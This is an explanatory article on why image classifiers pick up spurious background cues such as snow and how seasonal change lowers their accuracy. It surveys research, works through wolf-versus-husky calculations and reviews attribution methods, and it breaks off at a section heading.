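# Why the features image classifiers learn are hard to inspect, and how spurious features make seasonal change harmful

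## Image features, spurious cues and the problem of season

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "moose", "red deer" or "empty frame". Ecologists use classifiers on wildlife camera photographs, hospitals on X-rays, and mapping agencies on satellite images. Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by training the network on pictures labelled by people. During training, the network learns features, which are properties of an image that it computes and uses, whether or not people have names for them.

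Some of the features an image classifier learns describe the animal in the picture, while others describe what usually surrounded that animal in the training photographs, such as snow, green leaves or low winter light. These surroundings change over the year, so a classifier that relies on them can score well for months and then get worse without its owners being able to see why.

### From pixels to a label

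The network receives a picture as a grid of numbers. In a convolutional network, the dominant design for image recognition after 2012, the first layer multiplies small patches of the grid by its weights and adds up the results, so that each unit gives a high value wherever a certain pattern occurs. Each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it. According to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), the first layer typically detects edges at particular angles, the second detects small arrangements of edges, the third detects parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect whole objects. The last layer holds one set of weights for each label. It multiplies the final features by each set and adds up the results, and the network outputs the label with the highest total.

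Training starts from random weights. The program compares the network's answers with the correct labels, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, moves each one slightly, and repeats this many times. The procedure contains no instructions about antlers or snow, and it selects features only by whether they lower the error on the training pictures.

Researchers used to design image features by hand. In 2012, a deep network nearly halved the error rate in the ImageNet competition, which involved sorting photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) recall in *Deep Learning for AI* that the field then quickly dropped its hand-engineered methods.

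Some of the features that training produces are easy to guess. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined single units of the classifier InceptionV1 and found curve detectors in an early layer and, in a later layer, a dog-head detector that combines eyes, snout, fur and tongue. They also found units they had not anticipated, which respond when one side of a patch holds fine detail and the other side is smooth. These seem to help locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. As Cammarata and colleagues point out in *Curve Detectors*, training rewarded the network only for naming categories, so even the curve detectors were an unplanned by-product.

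Researchers still disagree about what kind of features image classifiers learn. For some years the common view was that convolutional networks rely on surface texture and largely ignore shape, and Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) repeated it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and found that the networks depend mostly on local shape. They also found that models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for aerial and satellite images more on texture.

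Many users no longer train the features themselves. They take a large model trained on captioned pictures, such as CLIP or SigLIP 2, and either apply it zero-shot, meaning without further training on their own data, or freeze its features and train only a small final layer. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes both practices and singles out misleading backgrounds as a source of error in such models. The features come from pictures that someone else collected. CLIP, for example, tends to treat railway tracks as a sign of a train, which *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes to how often the two appear together in CLIP's training data.

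### Core and spurious features

A core feature is one that the task itself ties to the label. If the task is to name an animal, body shape is a core feature, because the name refers to the animal's body. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but the task doesn't connect it to the label. The standard example is snow behind wolves.

Core and spurious features are hard to distinguish precisely. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) count an attribute as core if it is always part of the object's definition, as limbs are for a dog, and as spurious if it only tends to appear with the object, like food or flowers. They say even their more formal definition is incomplete because it leaves out other confounding factors.

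A model can use a spurious feature alongside the core ones or in place of them. *When more precision is worse* (2026) gives the example of a system that should flag people standing dangerously close to railway tracks. If every training picture of someone in danger comes from one location, the system may learn to recognize that location instead of judging the distance between person and track.

Neuhaus and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, add a test for harm, counting a spurious feature as harmful if it is enough on its own to trigger the label when the object is absent. Bird feeders were harmful in this sense for "hummingbird", because the classifier gave that label to pictures of bees on a feeder, although "bee" was one of its classes.

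### When the background helps

People also use backgrounds to recognize objects. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed participants photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to type the name of a marked object, with 80 people in each experiment. Participants named 14% of tiny objects correctly when they saw nothing around the object. Their accuracy was 4.7 times as high when they saw the whole scene, but only 1.1 times as high for the largest objects.

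An unfitting scene can also mislead people. In *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021) pasted objects onto scenes and found that people named the objects more accurately when they fitted the scene. Most of that gap came from interference by unfitting scenes. People were less accurate with an unfitting scene than with a scrambled background, but not significantly more accurate with a fitting one. In *When Pigs Fly* (2021), people found small objects that appeared to defy gravity slightly harder to recognise than the same objects with no scene.

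Background can be useful evidence, so it would be odd to treat every use of it as an error. A photograph of a half-hidden bear may show too little of the animal to settle the species, and the habitat then carries real information. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to calling all links between objects and backgrounds spurious. Whether background helps depends on the model. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), InternVL named 91% of objects correctly in full scenes and 76% with the scene masked out, while LLaVA improved from 62% to 71% when the scene was masked. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) found that spurious features helped a single classifier on some classes and hurt it on others.

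The most systematic measurements come from *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026), which covers 35 models. Removing the natural background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. When the object was painted out and only the background remained, six models still chose the right label 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand labels. The researchers then pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds that varied in how well they fitted the object. Every model was less accurate on the worst-fitting pairs than on the best-fitting ones, by 9 to 19 points.

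Natural scenes caused most of the interference, which matters for outdoor photographs, though some backgrounds, more often human-made ones, had the opposite effect. The steady decline depends on measuring fit by how similar the two classes' representations are in trained classifiers. Measuring it by distance in a dictionary-like word database gave curves with different shapes.

The harm begins when the link between cue and label changes. If cows stand on grass in nearly every training picture, grass is a good clue until someone photographs a cow on a beach. Janouskova and colleagues show a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow points towards a snow leopard. The background is no less visible than before, and the model uses it just as it did in training, but it now supports the wrong answer. (There is a formal account of how the resulting loss depends on the weight a model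 gives to the cue.)

### Why the usual test misses it

Such a change is called distribution shift, a difference between the images or labels a model was trained on and those encountered in use. The usual test of a classifier excludes this shift, because engineers split one set of pictures at random, train on the larger part and test on the rest. The test reveals when a model has merely memorised its training pictures, but it cannot reveal a spurious feature, because any accidental link between snow and wolves appears in both parts.

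In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features are enough to solve this task: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. A random test split has the same arrangement, so a network using any of these features would do well, and its score would not show which one it had learned. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position. A convolutional network's design makes it insensitive to position, so it could not have used this shortcut, but it could still have learned others.

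Geirhos and colleagues retell a more serious case from earlier work, in which a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used this to predict pneumonia, which was more common at some hospitals than at others. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) concludes that error rates are often not enough to judge a classifier and that somebody has to examine how it reaches its answers.

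More pictures do not necessarily help, because a million photographs taken from June to August still contain many green leaves and hardly any snow, as does any random sample of them. Bengio and colleagues say that it is unrealistic to assume that training and test data match, and that even the best systems tend to perform worse in the field than in the laboratory.

### The tank that was really the weather

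The best-known example of the problem is a story about an early neural network that the army trained to spot tanks partly hidden among trees. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the network did very well, even on photographs not used in training. But when the researchers took new pictures in the same woods, it failed completely. Someone eventually noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

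The tank story is probably untrue. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions of it and found that they contradict each other on almost everything, including whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, whether the sunny photographs showed the tanks or the empty woods, and whether the mistake was discovered within hours or in front of military officers. No version leads back to a primary source.

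The tank story probably began with a question from the audience. *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a LessWrong post, reproduces an email from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin about a talk he had attended in Los Angeles about half a century earlier. The talk described a network that detected tanks, and Fredkin stood up and suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. Gwern's best candidate for the research behind the talk is a project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, whose image processing included a filter that removes absolute brightness. The Army classified their later reports, so nobody was in a position to correct the rumour.

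Gwern also argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Engineers now routinely vary the brightness and colour of training pictures, start from networks already trained on a wide variety of photographs, and check which regions of an image influence the answer. When researchers tested a car classifier on a different collection of images from the one it was trained on, accuracy fell from 57% to 36%, still well above zero.

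This is a fair objection to the usual version of the story, in which the classifier's accuracy falls to chance. It is less reassuring about seasonal change, because varying the brightness of a summer photograph does not add snow, and a loss of 21 points would ruin most wildlife surveys.

Gwern lists several real cases of classifiers relying on spurious cues. Thomas Dietterich's group photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol differently on different days, and the classifier relied on the bubbles instead of the insects. A map of the influential image regions revealed the problem. But anecdotes do not show how often classifiers do this or how much it reduces accuracy, and they change in the retelling. For example, researchers deliberately trained a flawed classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, but people often describe the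 flaw as an accident.

### What changes between summer and winter

Season is a useful case because the shift is large, regular and known in advance. At a site with cold winters, much of the picture changes:

- Snow covers the grass, soil and fallen leaves behind the animals.
- Deciduous trees lose their leaves. Green backgrounds turn brown or grey, and branches no longer hide what stands behind them.
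- The sun is lower and the days are shorter, so shadows lengthen and a wildlife camera takes more of its pictures in the dark.
- Different animals are about. Bears are in their dens and many birds have left, which alters the class mix, the share of each class among the images.
- The animals themselves look different. Coats thicken, snowshoe hares turn white, and bull moose drop their antlers.
- Image quality suffers from frost on the lens, fog and falling snow.

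These changes cause different kinds of error. Snow and bare trees change the surroundings, so a spurious feature based on them can stop predicting the species. A white coat changes the animal itself, so a classifier that used only core features could still fail on a white hare if it was trained only on brown ones. A new mix of species can lower average accuracy even if each species is as easy to recognise as before, because the difficult ones have become more common. Poor accuracy in winter therefore does not prove that a model was relying on the background.

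That leaves two questions for anyone who wants to run a classifier all year round. Before the season changes, can people see what the model relies on? When it does change, does the model's accuracy fall, and by how much?

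## Theory of why classifiers learn spurious features and when a new season hurts

A classifier can rely on snow for two reasons. Snow may be the best evidence in the training pictures, in which case relying on it is correct until the season changes. Or the animal may be the better evidence, but the classifier learns to rely on snow anyway. The two cases need different remedies, so it helps to work through an example that separates them.

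### A calculation with wolves and huskies

Suppose that wolves and huskies are equally common and that a classifier has only two cues. The animal cue combines body, face and coat, and it indicates the right species in 80% of the training pictures. The snow cue indicates a wolf when there is snow and a husky when the ground is bare, and it is right in 95% of them. Suppose also that the cues err independently within each species, so a wolf that looks like a husky is as likely as any other wolf to be standing on snow.

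The best way to combine such cues is to add their log-odds. A cue that is right 80% of the time gives odds of 4 to 1 for the species it points to, and ln 4 is 1.39. The snow cue gives odds of 19 to 1, and ln 19 is 2.94. Evidence for a wolf is positive, evidence for a husky is negative, and the classifier outputs "wolf" if the total is above zero. Whenever the cues disagree, the snow cue outweighs the animal cue by 2.94 to 1.39. The classifier follows the snow cue in every picture and scores 95%, and no other rule using these cues can do better.

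In a summer without snow, the snow cue contributes −2.94 for every animal. Even an animal that looks like a wolf gets 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.55, so the classifier calls every animal a husky and scores 50%. A classifier that used only the animal cue would have scored 80% in both seasons, but few engineers would have chosen it because it would have scored 15 points lower in the usual test.

If the animal cue is instead right 98% of the time, its log-odds rise to ln 49 = 3.89, which is more than snow's 2.94, so the best classifier follows the animal whenever the cues disagree. Its accuracy is 98% in both winter and summer, and only its confidence changes. For a wolf that looks like a wolf, the classifier's odds in favor of "wolf" are 931 to 1 on snow and about 2.6 to 1 on bare ground.

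If a classifier fails in summer even though the animal was the better cue, the failure needs a further cause. Sometimes that cause is just more cues. Add bare branches as a third cue, right 90% of the time, with log-odds of ln 9 = 2.20. Snow and branches together now reach 5.14 and outweigh the animal. The best classifier gains about one point in winter, from 98% to 99.2%, and in summer it again calls every animal a husky. (This assumes that snow and bare branches are independent within each species. Both come with winter, so in practice the second adds less.)

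The strength of the animal evidence also varies from picture to picture. A clear side view might give odds of 1,000 to 1, and a tail behind a tree 3 to 1. Without snow, the two-cue classifier misses every wolf whose appearance gives odds below 19 to 1. Real seasonal losses in accuracy should therefore often be partial, with half-hidden animals missed first.

### Simplicity bias

In all of these cases the classifier makes the best possible use of its training pictures, but neural networks do not always do that. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that a trained network can rely on a simple cue even when better ones are available. The paper measures a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary a classifier needs to separate the classes. A single cut is enough if the two classes lie on either side of one point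 on a scale, but the classifier needs six cuts if they lie in seven alternating bands.

Their closest match to the wolf example used lists of 50 numbers instead of pictures. One number needed only a single cut to separate the classes, but it was uninformative in a tenth of the examples, so a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time. Each of the other numbers separated the classes perfectly but needed six cuts. Networks of six sizes all scored between 94% and 95%. When the researchers shuffled the simple number among the examples, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the networks were using nothing else. The same networks reached 100% when trained without the simple number. They had enough capacity and examples to learn the better cues, but the easier cue kept them from doing so.

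The same group ran a version with images, joining a handwritten digit to a small photograph. A zero always appeared with a car, and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks scored 100% by using only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

It is less certain how far this applies to snow and wolves. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that real spurious features are simple. The hypothesis is plausible for snow, which is large, bright and much the same in every picture. But as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, researchers demonstrated the effect on partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. The result for joined images is also in dispute. *From the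 Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the task, ranks the features inside the networks by importance, and finds that networks generally respond to the photograph.

The bias also depends on how engineers train the network. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that networks relied less on spurious cues when each training step changed the weights more. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes), on digits with a spurious pixel added. Gradient descent has the stronger simplicity bias, which is harmful only if the simple feature is the spurious one. It did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature.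 When the pixel was bright, Muon did better because it learned both features at once.

Simplicity bias is a circular explanation if "simple" just means "whatever networks learn first". *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists more than half a dozen competing definitions of simplicity and finds no consensus. Paren's experiments used strings of bits, where the length of the string sets the difficulty. Transformers, the design behind many newer models, handled noisy features better than plain networks did but were worse at learning complicated ones. These results may not carry over to photographs.

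Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, avoid the circle by measuring each feature's complexity separately, on data where no other feature is of any use. They then predict which feature a network will choose when several are present. Their theory treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is

L(rule) + N × (average bits needed per label, given the rule),

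where L(rule) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and N is the number of training pictures. With few pictures, the first term dominates and a short, crude rule is best. With many pictures, accuracy matters more.

In the second wolf example, a snow rule that is right 95% of the time leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty per label, and an animal rule that is right 98% of the time leaves 0.141. Suppose the animal rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe. Its lower uncertainty per label then makes up for the longer description only after about 69,000 pictures. A network trained on 20,000 pictures would rely on snow and fail in summer.

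In the first wolf example, the classifier never switches from snow to the animal, because snow is both simpler and more accurate. If the background is informative but hard to learn, extra data makes things worse, because the classifier eventually learns to use the background. Marty and colleagues tested this with coloured digits that each carried one of many small watermarks. As they added training images, the networks' reliance on the digit's shape rose, peaked, and then fell as the networks learned the watermarks. Across their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory assumes that a network uses one kind of feature at a time, but real networks switched gradually and used a blend in between.

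### Failure when the task is easy

So far the animal cue has been either too weak or too complicated. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked whether classifiers would still rely on the background if it were neither. They studied tasks that meet five conditions:

- The core feature predicts the label perfectly.
- The core feature looks the same in training and in use.
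- Core and spurious features are independent within each class.
- The spurious feature has only two values in training, such as snow and no snow.
- The input presents the two kinds of feature separately.

Under these conditions, a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features like the last layer of a network, could ignore the background. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that it may still use the background, for two reasons.

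One reason classifiers learn spurious features is called geometric skew. Many settings of the weights separate the training pictures by a given margin, and long training tends towards the setting with the smallest weights. Separating many pictures takes larger weights than separating a few, probably because a bigger collection contains more difficult cases. For example, suppose 950 pictures fit the snow rule and 50 break it. A classifier that ignores snow needs animal weights large enough to separate all 1,000. If it uses snow for the 950, it needs the animal features only for the other 50, which takes much smaller weights. Using snow therefore makes the weights smaller overall, so training moves towards that solution.

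The theorem puts limits on the resulting snow weight. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions divided by the size needed for all the pictures. Then

1 − 2√r ≤ snow weight ≤ 1/r − 1.

The snow weight is at least 0.8 when r is 0.01, and zero or less when r is 1. Reversing the snow cue lowers a picture's score by twice the snow weight. The pictures closest to the boundary have a score of 1, so the classifier misclassifies them if the weight is above 0.5, which the theorem guarantees when r is below one sixteenth. Fewer exceptions make r smaller, which is why a few wolves on grass in the training set help little.

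The other reason, statistical skew, arises because training stops before the classifier has corrected its early reliance on spurious features. At the start every picture has about the same error, so the first step strengthens each feature according to how often it agrees with the label. A snow cue that agrees in 95% of pictures and disagrees in 5% is strengthened 0.9 times as much as a perfect cue on the same scale. Later steps would undo this, but they shrink as the error shrinks, so the influence of snow relative to the animal falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving this influence requires roughly squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

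To isolate this effect in real networks, the researchers made two copies of a set of images, adding a cue that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed with it in the other. They then duplicated the images in the agreeing copy until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication added no distinct images, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue. Wildlife cameras that shoot in bursts may create a similar imbalance when they photograph one wolf twenty times on one snowy morning.

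The proofs cover only linear classifiers, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks to fail in other ways too. Their second condition also excludes part of the seasonal problem, because a hare that turns white in winter looks different in training and in use.

### Shortcuts in shading and texture

Unlike snow, some shortcuts are not visible, because they lie in the mix of wave patterns that add up to form any image. Broad, low-frequency patterns carry gradual changes such as shading, and narrow, high-frequency patterns carry fine detail such as fur.

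Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough to trigger the right label. When they kept only about 5% of the frequencies in each picture, both convolutional networks and transformers still labeled some classes correctly. These shortcuts mostly correspond to texture. They helped on new test sets that preserved texture and hurt on sketches, paintings and other renditions, so whether such a shortcut is harmful depends on what changes between the training and test images.

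*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest real-image counterpart to the second wolf example. The researchers trained networks on tissue slides, fabrics, ground surfaces and other images in which texture matters more than shape. The networks got most of their accuracy from a few of the lowest frequencies, which the researchers identify with background features such as shading and camera effects. Removing those frequencies from both the training and the test images raised accuracy on ordinary test images by up to 10%, because the finer detail was better evidence and the networks had left much of it unused.

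The gain from removing low frequencies was only 0.6% on a standard set of everyday objects, so the effect may be weaker for animals with distinctive outlines. But the researchers also used photographs of things like rabbits and flowers in six settings, including autumn. When they trained on four settings and tested on another, removing the low frequencies improved accuracy by up to 8%. Snow cover and low sun change the shading over large parts of a picture, and these networks relied most on that shading.

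### Predictive features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot perceive. Their evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer.

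"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment that began with a normally trained classifier for ten kinds of object. The researchers subtly altered each training picture until the classifier gave it a different label, such as "cat" for a dog, and then relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the new set looked mislabelled. They trained a fresh network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It scored 63.3% when the new labels had been chosen at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what a person can see would have learned the wrong answers. The network still scored 43.7%. The invisible alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the correct labels in ordinary photographs.

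Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. For example, an explanation of a wolf classifier only in terms of ears and snow might leave out much of what the classifier uses.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether these features are discoveries about the world or artefacts of the networks. An artefact here is a regular pattern that comes from the interaction between an instrument and the world, like lens flare in a photograph. It can be useful for prediction and still mislead. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a naive listener may conclude that the horn itself has changed.

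Real features are hard to distinguish from errors. Buckner discusses the Gibbs phenomenon, an overshoot that appears when a sum of waves approximates a sudden jump. In a heart recording, the overshoot could help to locate the beats, but it would give a false voltage to someone calibrating a pacemaker, so whether it counts as an error depends on the purpose. Features that most people cannot see can also be real, such as the colours that many animals see in birds' plumage. Buckner suggests triangulation, which means training many different kinds of model on the same data and putting more trust in a feature that keeps turning up.

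Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in effect ran such a test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made images that contained only the invisible features and trained networks on them in several ways. On a set of 200 object classes, networks trained with labels reached 65% of the accuracy they reach with normal images. Networks trained by contrastive learning, which uses no labels and teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture, reached only 7%. With images restricted to the more visible features, the figures were 88% and 78%. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible features are shortcuts specific to one style of training.

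That counts against calling these features discoveries, but they can still do harm because most wildlife classifiers learn from labels. They also do not explain every adversarial example. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got the same result. But they also altered pictures in ways that fooled one network and not others trained identically. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, the network gave 86% of these pictures their original label again, which suggests that the alterations exploited a flaw in that network rather than a feature of the data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that some of the seemingly meaningless patterns are tied to visible features, while others are quirks of a dataset, independent of those features.

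A feature can be a real pattern and still stop working when the season changes, as snow stops predicting wolves in June. Buckner borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date fits "green" and "grue" equally well. Photographs taken in one winter likewise fit both a rule based on how wolves look and a rule based on the snow they stand on, and nothing in the photographs shows which rule will keep working.

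### Four ways a season can lower accuracy

A new season can cause errors in four ways, and a snow cue that no longer predicts the class is only one of them. Barsbey and colleagues distinguish a change in the class mix from a change in how each class looks, which may affect only the spurious features or the core ones too. The fourth way is a change in image quality.

| Route | Example | Observation that points to it |
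|---|---|---|
| A spurious cue breaks | Snow melts from behind the wolves | Errors follow the background. Wolves on leftover snow still get the right label. |
| A core cue vanishes or changes | Hares turn white, moose drop their antlers | Errors follow the animal. White hares get the wrong label on any background, and brown hares do not. |
| The class mix changes | An easy species leaves for the winter | Accuracy for each species stays the same, and only the average moves. |
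| Image quality falls | Frost, fog, long nights | Errors follow the clarity of the picture. Clear pictures from the same week score as before. |

The class mix is the easiest to check. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of huskies and 70% of wolves. Its overall accuracy is 82.5% when the two are equally common, but falls to 75% if wolves rise to 80% of the animals, even though it recognises each as well as before. The mix can also hide a failure. The snow-following classifier from the first wolf example misses every wolf in summer, but still scores 90% if nine in ten animals are huskies.

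Researchers can test for a spurious cue by keeping the animal and changing the background. Cutting and pasting may itself confuse a classifier, so the fair comparison is with the same animal pasted onto another background of the original kind. Researchers can run the test before summer by shuffling the backgrounds among the winter pictures, as Shah and colleagues did with their simple number. This would reduce the first wolf classifier's accuracy to 50% and leave the second's at 98%. If a classifier mislabels a clearly pictured animal on every background, a change in the animal itself is probably the cause.

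The effect of image quality is harder to isolate. Adding fog or blur to summer pictures shows how much accuracy falls, but not which feature was damaged. In Şirin and colleagues' experiments, light fog lowered accuracy by as much as 70% on texture tasks, while light blur made little difference. Fog alters the low frequencies that the networks relied on, and removing those frequencies raised accuracy in fog by up to 40%. Much of the apparent effect of image quality was therefore due to fog disrupting a spurious cue.

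A change of colour can also lower accuracy, even when colour has no visible link to the label. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs, tinting most of them blue and a minority green regardless of species. When they tinted every test picture green, accuracy fell by about 20% or more. They traced the loss to a hidden association between the label and the difference between two colour channels. Seasonal light also tints pictures, so spurious features may be involved even when the colour changes equally across all species.

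The routes can also combine. In the second wolf example, the classifier is still right without snow because the animal's log-odds of 3.89 exceed the background's 2.94. Suppose that a thinner summer coat lowers the animal's log-odds to 2. On snow, the total would be 4.94, and the classifier would still be right. Without snow, the total would be 2 − 2.94 = −0.94, and the classifier would label the wolf a husky. Neither change causes an error alone, so a study that tests them one at a time would miss the problem.

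## How explanation methods work and what they leave out

The wolf classifiers in the worked examples needed no explanation method, because each had only two or three named cues, with a weight for each. The first classifier's score for "wolf" is 1.39a + 2.94s, where a is the animal cue and s is the snow cue, each +1 when it points to a wolf and −1 when it points to a husky. Anyone who reads the two weights can predict what happens when the snow melts. A real classifier typically takes in more than a hundred thousand pixel values and has millions of weights, which aren't labelled with cues such as snow.

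Explanation methods are meant to produce something as readable as those two weights. Most produce an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which scores each pixel or region of a picture by its contribution to the model's output. Concept methods score an idea the user supplies, such as "snow", and influence methods rank the training pictures.

### Input gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest map measures how much the score S for a class would change if each pixel of the picture x changed very slightly:

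E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

Training computes how the error depends on each weight by working backwards through the network. The same method can compute how the score for a class depends on each pixel, which is called the gradient. As a picture, the gradient looks speckled and is brightest at the pixels where a small change would affect the score most.

For the first wolf classifier, the gradient with respect to the two cues is (1.39, 2.94). These are exactly the classifier's weights, but they are the same for every photograph, with or without snow. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives each cue's contribution to the score for a particular photograph, so on bare ground the snow cue contributes −2.94. Several other methods are variations on this product.

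Gradients become less reliable when the score does not change linearly with the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although removing the input would return the score to 0. Similarly, if a little snow is enough to bring a classifier's wolf score to its maximum, the gradient for snow could be close to zero in a photo of a deep snowfield, because slightly less snow would barely change the score.

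SmoothGrad deals with the speckle. It adds random noise to the picture N times and averages the resulting maps:

E_SG(x) = (1/N) × Σ E(x + noise_i).

SmoothGrad's averaged map is easier to look at, but it still measures sensitivity to small changes. If the flat stretch is wider than the noise, SmoothGrad gives zero as well.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to solve the problem of flat stretches. The user picks a baseline x′ that stands for "nothing there", usually a black image, and the method adds up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the picture. The attribution of pixel i is

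IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

where F is the model's output. In practice a program fades the picture in from black over 20 to 300 steps and averages the gradients. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the example with the flat stretch, the input now gets an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the score.

The result depends on the baseline. A pixel with the same value in the picture and the baseline gets zero attribution, even if the network relies on it. With a black baseline, a black bear's darkest fur therefore gets almost no attribution, while white snow differs from the baseline as much as a pixel can. A white baseline would reverse this.

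Methods whose attributions add up to the right total can also disagree about how to share credit between features that work together. Suppose a "wolf" score equals the smaller of two quantities, wolf-like fur at 1 and snow at 3. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the fur all the credit and the snow none. Shapley values, the basis of the popular method SHAP, average over every order in which the features could appear and give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss the same function but not the wolf example, call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". The first answer would mislead someone preparing the classifier for summer, because the score drops to zero without snow.

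### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer produces many feature maps, which are small grids showing where in the picture each learned feature is active. If A^k is the k-th feature map, with Z cells, Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score over the map to get its weight, and then adds up the weighted maps:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij,

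map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The user sees a soft patch of colour over part of the photograph, often the animal.

Producing that patch of colour discards much of the information in the network. A common network, ResNet-50, reduces a picture 224 pixels wide to a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, enough to hold a distant deer and the snow around it. ReLU removes regions that count against the class. The sum also merges 2,048 feature maps into one, which hides which maps were active, the best available clue to what the network had detected there. If one map responds to fur and another to snow crust, and both are active in the same cell, the patch looks the same whichever of them raised the score.

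Transformers have a similar problem. They cut a picture into square patches before processing it, and most attribution methods for them score whole patches. According to *Learn to Rank* (2026), the resulting maps are coarse and spatially imprecise when enlarged to the size of the picture.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the network's weights. It runs the classifier on many altered copies of one picture:

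1. A program divides the picture into regions of similar colour, perhaps 50 of them.
2. It makes many copies, each with a random selection of regions greyed out.
3. The classifier scores every copy.
4. The program fits a linear model that predicts the score from which regions are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

LIME shows the user the few image regions with the largest weights. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the method in 2016 and demonstrated it on a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow.

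A linear model gives each region a fixed number of points, so it cannot represent a rule such as "snow counts only if there is also fur". The explanation also depends on what replaces the hidden regions, since the classifier probably never saw a grey hole in a snowfield during training. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the altered copies are not guaranteed to differ enough from the original to escape a range where the score is flat, and that the method takes a lot of computation for images because there are so many pixels to vary.

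### A map gives a place and not a property

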